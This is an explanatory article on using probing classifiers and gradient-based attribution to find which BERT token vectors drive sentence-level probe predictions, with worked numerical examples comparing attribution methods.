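# Using gradient attribution to find which BERT token vectors drive a probing classifier

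## BERT's token vectors, probing classifiers and probing accuracy

BERT is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, which other programs can use for tasks such as classifying sentences or answering questions. Researchers at Google released it in 2018. In the standard version, each word or piece of a word has its own list of 768 numbers at each of 12 layers. Nobody can tell by inspecting such a list whether it records, say, the tense of a verb, so researchers often train a probing classifier, or probe, a small model that learns to predict one property of a sentence from BERT's numbers. If the probe does well on new sentences, the numbers carry information about that property. Gradient attribution scores how much each word or word piece contributed to the probe's prediction. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi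 and Pilehvar (2021) combined the two methods, which to their knowledge nobody had done before in layer-by-layer probing of a pre-trained language model.

### From a sentence to token vectors

The sentence "the glass broke and i cut myself ." is an example from Mohebbi and colleagues. It is in lower case because the version of BERT they studied, BERT-base-uncased, ignores capitals. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. All seven words are common enough to have their own entries, and the full stop has one too, so the sentence becomes eight tokens.

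BERT's tokenizer splits a rarer word into pieces and marks every piece after the first with "##". A plural noun missing from the vocabulary may become a stem followed by the token "##s", and a third-person verb may end in the same token. The tokenizer split about 8% of the words in the data used in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019).

The tokenizer then adds two special tokens that stand for no word. [CLS] goes at the front, and its vector often serves as a summary of the whole input. [SEP] goes at the end, and also between two texts when the input has two. The example is now ten tokens long:

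`[CLS] the glass broke and i cut myself . [SEP]`

Each token starts as the sum of three vectors, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues explained in *BERT* (2018). One represents the vocabulary entry, another the token's position in the sequence, and the third whether the token belongs to the first or second text. BERT needs the position vector because the next operation treats its input as an unordered set. Without it, the network could not distinguish "the glass broke and i cut myself" from the same words in any other order.

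The ten vectors then pass through the 12 layers of BERT-base. The main operation in a layer is self-attention, which 12 units called heads carry out in parallel. For token *i*, a head computes a weight for every token *j* in the sequence, including *i* itself, and outputs a weighted sum:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

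Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value vectors that the head computes from each token vector with learned matrices. The formula leaves out a scaling constant. The weights are positive and add up to one. The layer combines the outputs of its heads, adds the result to its input vector, and applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately.

Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so an attention head can update the vector at "broke" using "glass" to the left and "cut" to the right. After one layer, that vector already contains information from the other nine tokens, and the mixing continues for eleven more layers. "The token vector for *broke*" therefore refers to the vector at a given position and layer, and the information in it may have come from a different word.

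For this sentence, the 12 layers produce 120 token vectors, or 92,160 numbers. BERT learned its weights from two training tasks on books and Wikipedia: predicting masked-out words and predicting whether one passage followed another in the original text. Neither task used labels for tense or grammatical number.

### Training a probe and judging its accuracy

To build a tense probe, a researcher collects sentences with known tense labels, runs each one through BERT and stores the vectors from one layer. BERT's weights stay frozen while the probe trains. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that if the encoder could change too, it might rearrange its internal representations to suit the probing task, and the probe would no longer measure what BERT learned in pre-training. Most sentence probes take a single vector as input, either the [CLS] vector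 or an average of the token vectors. The probe computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

Probing accuracy is the share of held-out sentences for which that prediction is correct. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, uses a hypothetical score of 87.8 to show that a score can only be judged high or low by comparison. Researchers compare it with the score from guessing the most common answer, with the score of a probe trained on simpler word vectors or on an untrained copy of the network, and with an estimate of the best possible score. The probe itself can also inflate the score. In work that Belinkov reviews, Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and found that flexible, non-linear probes could often learn these too, by memorising them. A low score is also hard to interpret, since a different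 probe might detect information that this one missed.

### Five things to predict about a sentence

Most sentence-level probing of BERT uses tasks from the set of ten in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). Researchers call these the SentEval tasks, after the toolkit that distributes them. Mohebbi and colleagues analysed five of them.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Example |
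|---|---|---|
| SentLen | The number of words | "the glass broke and i cut myself ." has seven, leaving out the full stop |
| Tense | Whether the main-clause verb is present or past | "She reads the letter he wrote." is present |
| ObjNum | Whether the main clause's direct object is singular or plural | "The boy broke two glasses." is plural |
| BShift | Whether two adjacent words have changed places | "What you are doing out there?" is a swapped sentence |
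| CoordInv | Whether two coordinate clauses have changed places | "i cut myself and the glass broke ." is a swapped sentence |

Each task has 100,000 training sentences from a corpus of books, with 10,000 more for tuning and 10,000 for testing. The classes are equal in size, so guessing gets 50% on the four binary tasks. In the original SentLen task, a probe chose one of six length ranges; Mohebbi and colleagues had their probe estimate the length as a number. For Tense and ObjNum, Conneau and colleagues let no target word occur in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can't succeed by memorising particular verbs or nouns.

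An automatic parser labeled the sentences for Tense and ObjNum. When one of the researchers checked 200 test sentences per task by hand, 85% of the tense labels and 86.5% of the object labels were right. A probe that scores 90% on Tense must therefore agree with some of the parser's mistakes, though the sample is small. Labels in the swapping tasks can also be wrong, because a swap sometimes produces a good sentence. Crowd workers who judged a thousand examples matched the labels 98% of the time on BShift and 85% on CoordInv.

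### The layer picture of 2019

Two groups used scores of this kind in 2019 to find where BERT encodes different kinds of information. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained probes for all ten tasks on the [CLS] vector at every layer. They concluded that BERT encodes surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the top layers.

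Accuracy on sentence length fits this pattern well, peaking at 96.2% in layer 3 and falling to 69.5% in layer 12. A probe on the last layer of an untrained BERT with random weights could still predict length about 91% of the time, so training seems to replace this information with something else. Other tasks fit the pattern less well. In the grouping that Jawahar and colleagues adopted, BShift is a syntactic task and CoordInv a semantic one, yet accuracy on both peaks in layer 9. Tense is also grouped as semantic, but accuracy on it stays between 82% and 90% across all layers.

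Tenney and colleagues gave their probes only the vectors inside one or two marked stretches of a sentence, but let them use a weighted mixture of layers. The learned weights showed which layers helped most. Information about parts of speech appeared earliest in the network, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across almost all of them.

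That order is an average, and individual sentences depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers label "toronto" as a place. Probes on later layers first identify it as the thing being "smoked", and then label it as an organisation (the sports team).

Later work supports a weaker version of this picture. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, compared the layers at which 56 probing studies found syntax easiest to predict. Middle layers were the most prominent, but the studies typically describe the encoding there as "stronger, rather than exclusive". *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) partly confirms the order from syntax to meaning in newer, larger models. But interest in the approach has faded, according to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), because the older methods could not disentangle their results.

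### What accuracy leaves out

Layer-by-layer probing results do not show which tokens a probe relies on, and natural sentences usually contain several candidates. Most verbs in an English sentence share a tense. Conneau and colleagues found that in 95.2% of the Tense test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the majority tense of the sentence. For object number, the figure was 78.7%.

A probe can therefore do well on Tense without locating the main verb. Conneau and colleagues trained a probe on the average of pretrained word vectors, which contains no information about word order or context, and it reached 89.1% accuracy. Jawahar and colleagues got 90.0% with BERT's best layer. We can't tell from these two accuracies whether the BERT probe responds to the main verb, to all the verbs together, or to a [SEP] token in which attention has gathered the relevant information.

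A formula's gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

Suppose a token vector had two numbers, *a* and *b*, instead of 768, and a probe computed its logit for "past tense" as *z* = 3*a* − *b*². At *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the logit is −1. Increasing *a* by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, to −0.97, so the slope for *a* is 3. Increasing *b* by 0.01 instead lowers it to about −1.04, so the slope for *b* is about −4. The gradient is (3, −4). At this point, the logit is somewhat more sensitive to *b* than to *a*, and it rises when *b* falls.

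These slopes hold only at this point. At *b* = 0, the slope for *b* would be zero, so *b* would seem to have no effect on the logit, even though a large change in *b* would change it a lot.

For a probe on BERT, the same calculation gives 768 slopes per token vector, and standard software computes them all in one pass. There are several formulas for combining a vector's slopes into a single attribution score, and the researcher has to choose one.

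### Three questions to keep apart

Claims about probes often slide between three questions:

1. What can a classifier predict from BERT's vectors?
2. What does this particular probe read?
3. What does BERT itself use?

Probing accuracy is evidence of what a classifier can predict from BERT's token vectors, and the gradients of the classifier's output indicate which vectors its predictions depend on. Neither measure involves the task BERT was performing when it produced the vectors, because the probe's output is never fed back into BERT.

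A probe can predict a property well even when the model doesn't use that property for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders simpler than BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on the simplest encoder, which just adds up word vectors, still predicted tense 82% of the time, about as well as after training on mixed tenses. Much of that accuracy came from the pre-trained word vectors the encoder started with. When the same kind of encoder was trained on the full data, probing accuracy was 84% with pre-trained starting vectors and 60% with random ones.

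In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from BERT's final vectors and measured how well it could still predict words. A linear probe predicted whether a token begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting the directions in the vectors that allowed this left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Deleting part-of-speech information, which a probe could predict with 92% accuracy, reduced word prediction accuracy to 62%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls such remaining information "leftover".

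The deletion procedure removed more than the information it targeted. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the study and found that, for grammatical dependencies, deleting an equal number of random directions harmed word prediction even more than deleting the intended ones. With a more precise method, removing dependency information lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 79%, while random deletions had almost no effect. They did not repeat the phrase-boundary test, but the flaw they found hardly threatens its result. Word prediction was unharmed even though the procedure deleted too much, which is fairly good evidence that the last step of word prediction doesn't need phrase boundaries.

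Gradients can help show what BERT uses if they are gradients of BERT's own output. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. They then computed how sensitive BERT's error in guessing masked words was to each attention weight. From layer 5 upward, the gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small, so changing how much attention the token receives would barely alter the guesses, despite its large share. The gradient of a tense probe could not have shown this, because the probe plays no part in how BERT guesses masked words.

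## Setting up a probe that can be traced to tokens

A researcher who wants token scores has to plan for them before training the probe. The labels, the vectors the probe reads, its architecture and the output being explained all affect the scores, sometimes without changing the probe's accuracy.

### Labels

A probe learns whatever patterns its labels contain, including mistakes. In one SentEval task, SubjNum, the probe predicts whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural. Mohebbi and colleagues dropped this task after finding many wrong labels. "Jess had never done anything this wild in her life" is labeled "plural", as are sentences about Zeus, Lois and Tomas. The parser apparently treated the final "s" of a name at the start of a sentence as a plural ending.

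Errors like this can distort token scores more than they reduce accuracy. A probe that sees enough of these sentences may learn to treat names ending in "s" as plurals. A high score for "Jess" would then correctly describe the probe, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding about how BERT represents number.

When Conneau and colleagues checked labels by hand, 88% of the SubjNum labels were correct, slightly more than for Tense and ObjNum, which the 2021 study kept. Tense and ObjNum therefore need a search for systematic errors too. Probes can learn many of these errors. Conneau and colleagues trained an encoder to generate the same parser's trees, and probes on its vectors agreed with about 95% of the labels on both number tasks, more than the share that were correct.

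Simple baselines show which other cues correlate with the labels. Conneau and colleagues found that a classifier given only sentence length got 56.5% on Tense, slightly better than guessing. One given only word counts got 77.7%, even though it hadn't seen the target verbs in training. Its strongest cues for the past tense were other past-tense verbs, such as "sensed" and "lied". So if an attribution method gives a high score to a verb outside the main clause, it may be correctly identifying a cue the tense probe uses.

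### Pooling

A sentence probe needs a fixed-size input, but BERT produces one vector per token. The simplest solution is to use only the [CLS] vector. If a probe reads [CLS] at layer 6, changing the layer-6 vector at "broke" doesn't change the output, so the gradient for that vector is zero and [CLS] receives the entire score. The words influenced [CLS] through attention in layers 1 to 6, so tracing their influence means following the gradient back through those layers.

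The [CLS] vector may also be a poor summary of a sentence. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, studied the output that BERT computes from the final [CLS] vector for next-sentence prediction. Across 6,507 sentences, one direction accounted for over half of the variance in this output, and three directions accounted for 76%. The sentences at the extremes of these directions differed mostly in length, rare words and type of text.

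Mohebbi and colleagues instead averaged the token vectors of a layer. They kept [SEP] but left out [CLS] and padding (filler tokens that make all sentences in a batch the same length). Each of the *n* remaining token vectors has weight 1/*n* in the average, so each can receive its own score.

Averaging also improved accuracy on most tasks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the mean-pooled probes at five of the twelve layers, with the percentage-point difference from [CLS] in brackets.

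| Layer | SentLen | BShift | Tense | ObjNum | CoordInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 (+3) | 57 (+7) | 87 (+5) | 82 (+7) | 55 (+2) |
| 3 | 89 (+12) | 84 (+19) | 88 (+2) | 84 (+6) | 60 (+2) |
| 7 | 70 (+31) | 91 (+8) | 89 (0) | 86 (+5) | 74 (0) |
| 10 | 49 (+17) | 91 (+4) | 89 (0) | 84 (+4) | 74 (−4) |
| 12 | 44 (+19) | 89 (+2) | 89 (0) | 83 (+5) | 72 (−3) |

The largest gains are 31 points for sentence length at layer 7 and 19 points for BShift at layer 3. A sentence-length prediction counts as correct only if it rounds to the exact number of words. [CLS] gets about 39% at layer 7, which isn't comparable with the 83.7% that Jawahar and colleagues reported, because their task was to predict which of six length ranges a sentence falls in.

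On CoordInv, [CLS] does slightly better from layer 8 upward. One possible reason is that if the evidence for a swap sits in one token of a 25-token sentence, averaging shrinks it to a twenty-fifth, while attention can copy it into [CLS] at nearly full strength.

Attribution divides the probe's output among the token vectors that went into the average. Nikolaev and Padó consider an average less interpretable than a single token's vector because the average belongs to no particular part of the sentence. This is a fair objection to reading the average directly, but it is less of a concern when the output can be divided among the tokens.

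Another option is to train a probe on one token vector at a time. Its accuracy measures how well a classifier can predict the label from that position alone. A whole-sentence probe may not rely on that position if the same information is available in others.

A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) built such a probe, called GridLoc. In each layer, a small recurrent network processes the token vectors in sequence and assigns them weights that add up to one. GridLoc uses these weights to average the vectors, then combines the layers with another set of weights. The token weights look like ready-made attribution scores, and Niu and colleagues found a characteristic pattern of token positions for each task.

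The weights were less stable in other respects. On BShift, the layer with the highest weight varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in a run with a different random seed. A token's weight also doesn't measure its contribution, because a heavily weighted vector may hardly change the logit. And the recurrent network uses neighbouring vectors to set each weight, so a token can affect the output through the weights of other tokens. Plain averaging avoids both complications because it gives every token the same weight.

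### A linear probe or a hidden layer

A linear probe multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. When the input is mean-pooled, the probe's logit is therefore exactly a sum of one term per token plus a constant. The gradient is the same for every sentence, so doubling a change to a token vector doubles its effect on the logit.

A probe with a hidden layer computes a set of intermediate values, passes each through a curved function such as the sigmoid, and combines the results. Its gradient depends on the whole sentence, because every token affects where the intermediate values fall on the curve. A gradient-based score then describes the effect of small changes around that sentence's average token vector, and the scores may not add up to the logit.

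With one output per class, a linear tense probe on BERT-base has about 1,500 trainable parameters, and adding a hidden layer of 200 units raises that to about 154,000. A linear probe trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has a single best solution, so repeated runs on the same data should agree. A hidden-layer probe can reach similar accuracy with quite different weights.

A linear probe is somewhat less accurate than one with a hidden layer. Conneau and colleagues tested both on the same sentence vectors. For one encoder they had trained to translate English into French, the hidden layer raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.5% on Tense, from 86.3% to 89.1% on ObjNum and from 71.8% to 75.4% on CoordInv. They noted that the larger gains came on tasks that arguably need the most nuanced linguistic knowledge. These encoders predate BERT, so the gaps may differ for BERT.

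*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on frozen features from image models and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the labelled object. Probes with two or three layers did better than linear ones, particularly with a type of layer designed to be interpretable. But attributions can score well on this test by falling on the object even if the probe relied on the background, so the result doesn't establish that the deeper probes' attributions were more faithful.

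Mohebbi and colleagues' 2021 study most likely used a probe with a hidden layer. They don't describe the architecture, but they followed the settings of Jawahar and colleagues, who searched the range that SentEval recommends, as their code page, *interpret bert*, confirms. In the original experiments on these tasks, Conneau and colleagues searched over hidden layers of 50, 100 and 200 units with a sigmoid function. The attribution scores in the 2021 study are therefore probably local approximations, not exact divisions of a linear logit.

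A researcher can train both a linear probe and one with a hidden layer, then compare them. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for small networks trained on formal tasks. The hidden-layer probe was slightly more accurate on one group of models (96.9% against 96.1% in one transformer layer) and generally less accurate on another. The study's main result held with both probes.

### Which output to explain

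A two-class probe usually converts its two logits into probabilities. Mohebbi and colleagues introduce their method with the gradient of a logit, but define their final score with the gradient of a probability. Their blog post, *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, also gives the probability version. For a tense probe, the two are related as follows, where *p* is the probability of "past", the *z* terms are the logits, and *h* is any vector the probe reads:

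$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial h} = p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\partial (z_{\text{past}} - z_{\text{present}})}{\partial h}$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the probe gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%. Within one sentence, it scales all token scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. But in an average over many sentences, it gives a sentence at 50% about 25 times the weight of one at 99%. Either dividing each sentence's scores by the sum of their absolute values or taking the gradient of the difference between the logits instead of the probability removes this effect.

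A single logit from a two-logit probe is a poor choice of output to attribute to tokens. Suppose "broke" adds 2 to the logit for "past" and −1 to the logit for "present". Subtracting the same vector from the weights of both classes could change these contributions to −3 and −6. Both logits of any given sentence would change by the same amount, so the probabilities and training loss would stay the same, but "broke" would now lower the logit for "past". The difference between its two contributions is 3 before and after the subtraction.

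Gairola and colleagues demonstrated this problem with two linear image probes that made identical predictions. They tested the probes on grids of several images and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the image matching the class. The share was 65.7% for one probe and 11.9% for the other. They recommend training with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision and so penalises such shifts. With only two classes, the simplest remedy is a probe with one logit, where positive means "past" and negative means "present".

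For sentence length, a positive gradient-based score means that a token pushes the estimate up, and no class needs choosing.

In classification tasks, a researcher can explain either the correct class or the class the probe predicts. Mohebbi and colleagues chose the correct class because they wanted to explain the representations, not evaluate the classifier. For a two-class probe, this choice affects only the sign of the scores, because whatever raises the probability of "past" lowers that of "present" by the same amount. The sign does matter when averaging scores, and the "correct" class here is the one the parser assigned. Using a fixed direction, such as "past" minus "present" for every sentence, avoids relying on the parser's label and makes it easy to examine the probe's errors separately.

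### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random word labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. In this control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These results are for the first layer of ELMo, a language model older than BERT:

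| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on random labels. Shrinking the layer and using well-tuned weight decay both helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help, although it was then the most popular way to restrain probes.

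Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a baseline for probing accuracy. For sentence probes, though, giving each sentence its own random label doesn't measure memorisation. Nothing learned from the training sentences applies to the test sentences, so even the most flexible probe will score at chance. *Refit the Probe* shuffled labels across whole sequences, and on a task where guessing gets 50%, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. This kind of test can reveal a leak between training and test data, but selectivity is then just accuracy minus chance. The toolkit in *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) assigns random labels to individual examples unless the user supplies a control task, so users with sentence-level data should supply one.

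A useful control assigns a random label to each value of a recurring feature, such as a word or position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a language model's internal states would work when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore gave all states at a given position the same random label. For a sentence probe, a researcher could give every word a random label and assign each sentence the label of its first word. High accuracy would show that the probe can identify and memorise individual words even from averaged token vectors.

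Accuracy on random classes has no direct equivalent for regression. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the target numbers ten times, divided the error on the real targets by the average error on the shuffled targets, and subtracted the result from one. If a length probe is off by an average of one word on the real targets and five on the shuffled targets, its score is 0.8.

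However, low selectivity can also come from the vectors themselves. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests pointed the opposite way. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe predict random labels. That criticism seems right, because the control label depends only on the word, so vectors that preserve word identity make the control task easier for any probe. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same vectors, and less useful for comparing layers.

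In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as its final performance. If a sender and a receiver both have BERT's vectors for 100,000 sentences, sending the receiver the tense labels without a probe takes one bit per label, or 100,000 bits. With a probe, the sender transmits a first block of labels in full, both sides train a probe on it, and the probe's predictions help to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

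A probe might eventually reach 90% accuracy on each of two sets of vectors, with confidence to match. It then needs about 0.47 bits per label. If it reaches that level after 1,000 sentences on the first set, the total description length is about 47,000 bits. If it does no better than guessing on the second set until it has seen 50,000 sentences, the total is about 73,000 bits. The first set contains a much more regular pattern, although the final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov found description length more informative and more stable than standard probing accuracy.

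Later, Ferreira and colleagues listed description length as a measure their toolkit could accommodate, and Mohebbi and colleagues borrowed the reasoning behind it, that a strong regularity should show up with less data. The Mohebbi group therefore retrained its probes on a tenth of the sentences and compared the token scores. It didn't calculate description length or run a random-label control.

Niu and colleagues describe a more basic dispute, in which Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that BERT can't add linguistic information by processing a sentence, since everything in its vectors comes from the input. On that view, a better score at a higher layer can mean that information about tense is easier for a probe to extract, but not that the layer contains more of it. Description length measures this ease of extraction.

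### A default setup

For a two-class task, a linear probe with a single logit is a good default, trained with weight decay on the mean of one layer's token vectors, excluding [CLS] and padding. Its logit divides exactly among the tokens, so any surprising score comes from the vectors, the labels or the learned weights, not from an approximation. A positive score should favor the same class in every example. For sentence length, the same probe can output the predicted length as a number.

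A second probe with a small hidden layer, perhaps 10 to 50 units, shows what the linear probe misses. If it is clearly more accurate, as it may be on CoordInv, it is worth analyzing its scores separately, with several random seeds. The hidden-layer probe is the better starting point for replicating the 2021 study, since it probably produced the published scores.

It helps to read a few hundred labeled sentences before computing scores, especially those where the probe confidently predicts a different label. Isolated parser errors tend to turn up there. Systematic errors, such as labeling "Jess" as plural, may not, because the probe can learn to reproduce them, so the sample should also include sentences where the prediction matches the label.

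## Computing a score for each token

A probe that reads token vectors of two numbers each is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a sentence has three tokens, A, B and C, with these vectors at the probed layer:

$$h_A = (2, 1), \qquad h_B = (0, 1), \qquad h_C = (1, -2)$$

The tense probe is linear and has a single logit, which is positive for "past". Its weights are *w* = (1, 0.5) and its bias is *b* = −0.5. Averaging the token vectors gives the pooled vector (1, 0), so the logit is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The sigmoid function σ converts this to a probability of 0.622 for "past". An attribution method has to divide that result among A, B and C.

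### Why the gradient alone can't separate the tokens

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) adapts a gradient method from image recognition to text. The method approximates a class's score as a linear function of the word vectors, with one slope for each number in each vector. The absolute value of a slope is that number's importance. Averaging a word's absolute slopes gives one score for that word. The length of the word's vector of slopes, called the gradient norm, can also serve as the score.

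Li and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Each word passes through a different chain of operations on its way to the output, so the slopes differ between words. In "I hate the movie", the slopes were steepest for "hate" in all three of their networks.

Mean pooling removes these differences. Each of the *n* tokens affects the probe only through the pooled vector $\bar h$, where it has weight 1/*n*. By the chain rule, the gradient of the logit *z* for token *i* is

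$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \bar h}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *i*, so the gradient is the same for every token. In the example, A, B and C each have a gradient of (0.333, 0.167), with norm 0.373. Adding a hidden layer to the probe doesn't make the gradients differ, because the token vectors are averaged before they reach the probe.

The gradient norm can give tokens different scores if the gradient is traced back through BERT to the input words. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) used it this way on BERT classifiers in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, citing evidence that it was the most faithful method for finding words that give away the label. At the layer a mean-pooled probe reads, the gradient is the same for every token, so any difference between token scores has to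 come from the token vectors.

### Multiplying by the token vector

A slope measures sensitivity, which can differ a great deal from contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates this with two investments. After ten years, the first is worth 1.05 times the original amount and the second is worth ten times. An extra dollar therefore returns far more in the second investment. But someone who put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second ends up with $105,000 from the first and only $10,000 from the second. Each investment's contribution is its slope multiplied by the amount invested.

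Li and colleagues had a similar problem. Their simplest network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, yet almost all of the large gradients were in the second clause. Although the gradients didn't reflect it, the network evidently relied on "I hate the movie", because it classified the second clause alone as positive.

In *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which positions in a hidden layer mattered most to a network that classified film reviews and news stories. They started from the same linear approximation as Li and colleagues, but went further by taking the dot product of each position's gradient and its vector, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

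They gave two reasons for not using the gradient alone: it reflects only the effect of small changes, and it is fixed after training, so it can't depend on the input. The second reason is true of a linear probe's logit but not of their own networks, whose gradients vary with the sentence.

Mohebbi and colleagues adapted this score to probes:

$$\text{Score}_c(h_i) = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \bar h} \cdot h_i$$

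Here $y_c$ is the probe's output for class *c*. The same gradient applies to every token in the sentence, which is presumably what *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* means by saying that mean pooling simplifies the attribution.

With a linear probe, the score has an exact meaning if the output is the logit. The logit is

$$z = b + w \cdot \bar h = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w \cdot h_i$$

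The gradient of the logit with respect to the pooled vector is *w*, so each token's score is its projection, $w \cdot h_i$. The average of these scores equals the logit minus the bias. In the example, the scores are 2.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Their average is 1, which equals the logit of 0.5 minus the bias of −0.5.

Strictly speaking, gradient times input uses the gradient at the token vector, which is smaller by a factor of *n*. The scores are then 0.833, 0.167 and 0, and they add up to 1 instead of averaging to it. The 2021 formula omits this factor, which affects comparisons between sentences but not within one. A token with a projection of 2.5 adds 0.5 to the logit of a five-token sentence and 0.1 to the logit of a 25-token sentence, but the 2021 formula would score it 2.5 in both. Dividing by *n* is right for measuring how far a token moved the prediction, while the undivided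 score measures how far the token's vector points in the probe's direction.

C scores zero even though its vector is as long as A's, because its first number raises the logit by as much as its second lowers it. Some studies combine the products in a way that hides this cancellation. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, multiplied gradient and input number by number, then took the length of the resulting vector. Without the 1/*n*, this gives 2.06 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.41 for C in the example, which moves C from last place to second.

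*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to steer language models, instead adds up the components of each token's attribution, keeping their signs. For a linear probe, this is better than taking the attribution's length, because the probe computes its logit by adding up the same products, while the length doesn't correspond to anything the probe computes.

### From the logit to the probability

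The 2021 study scores the probability of the correct class, which multiplies each token's score by *p*(1 − *p*), the slope of the sigmoid at the sentence's logit. In the example, this factor is 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235, so the scores become 0.588, 0.118 and 0.

These scores no longer account exactly for the output. If all three token vectors were zero, the logit would equal the bias and the probability of "past" would be 0.378. The tokens raise that probability by 0.245, but the scores average 0.235.

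The two figures are close because the sigmoid is nearly straight between these points. For a sentence with a logit of 5, the scores would average 0.037, but the probability would rise by 0.616.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method that closes this gap. Instead of using the slopes at the actual input alone, it averages them along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance travelled. For text models, they recommend a baseline of all-zero vectors. With that baseline, the score of token *i* is

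$$\text{IG}_i = h_i \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\bigg|_{\alpha h}\, d\alpha$$

The subscript α*h* means the gradient is taken with every token vector shrunk to a fraction α of its full size. The scores add up to the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

For a two-class linear probe, the integral has a simple solution. Shrinking every token vector by α also shrinks the pooled vector by α, so the logit moves in a straight line from *b* to *z*. The gradient of the probability points in the direction of *w* throughout, and only its size changes. The result is

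$$\text{IG}_i = \frac{w \cdot h_i}{n} \times \frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(b)}{z - b}$$

The fraction on the right is the average slope of the sigmoid between *b* and *z*. It is always positive and the same for every token in the sentence. If *z* equals *b*, the slope at *b* replaces the fraction. In the example, the fraction is 0.245, so the scores are 0.204, 0.041 and 0, which add up to the rise in probability.

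| Score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, logit | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.373 | no meaning |
| Gradient times input, logit | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 formula, probability | 0.588 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.705 |
| Integrated gradients, probability | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.245 |

Every method in the table except the gradient norm multiplies the projections 2.5, 0.5 and 0 by a positive constant. These methods therefore rank the tokens identically, and A always scores five times as much as B.

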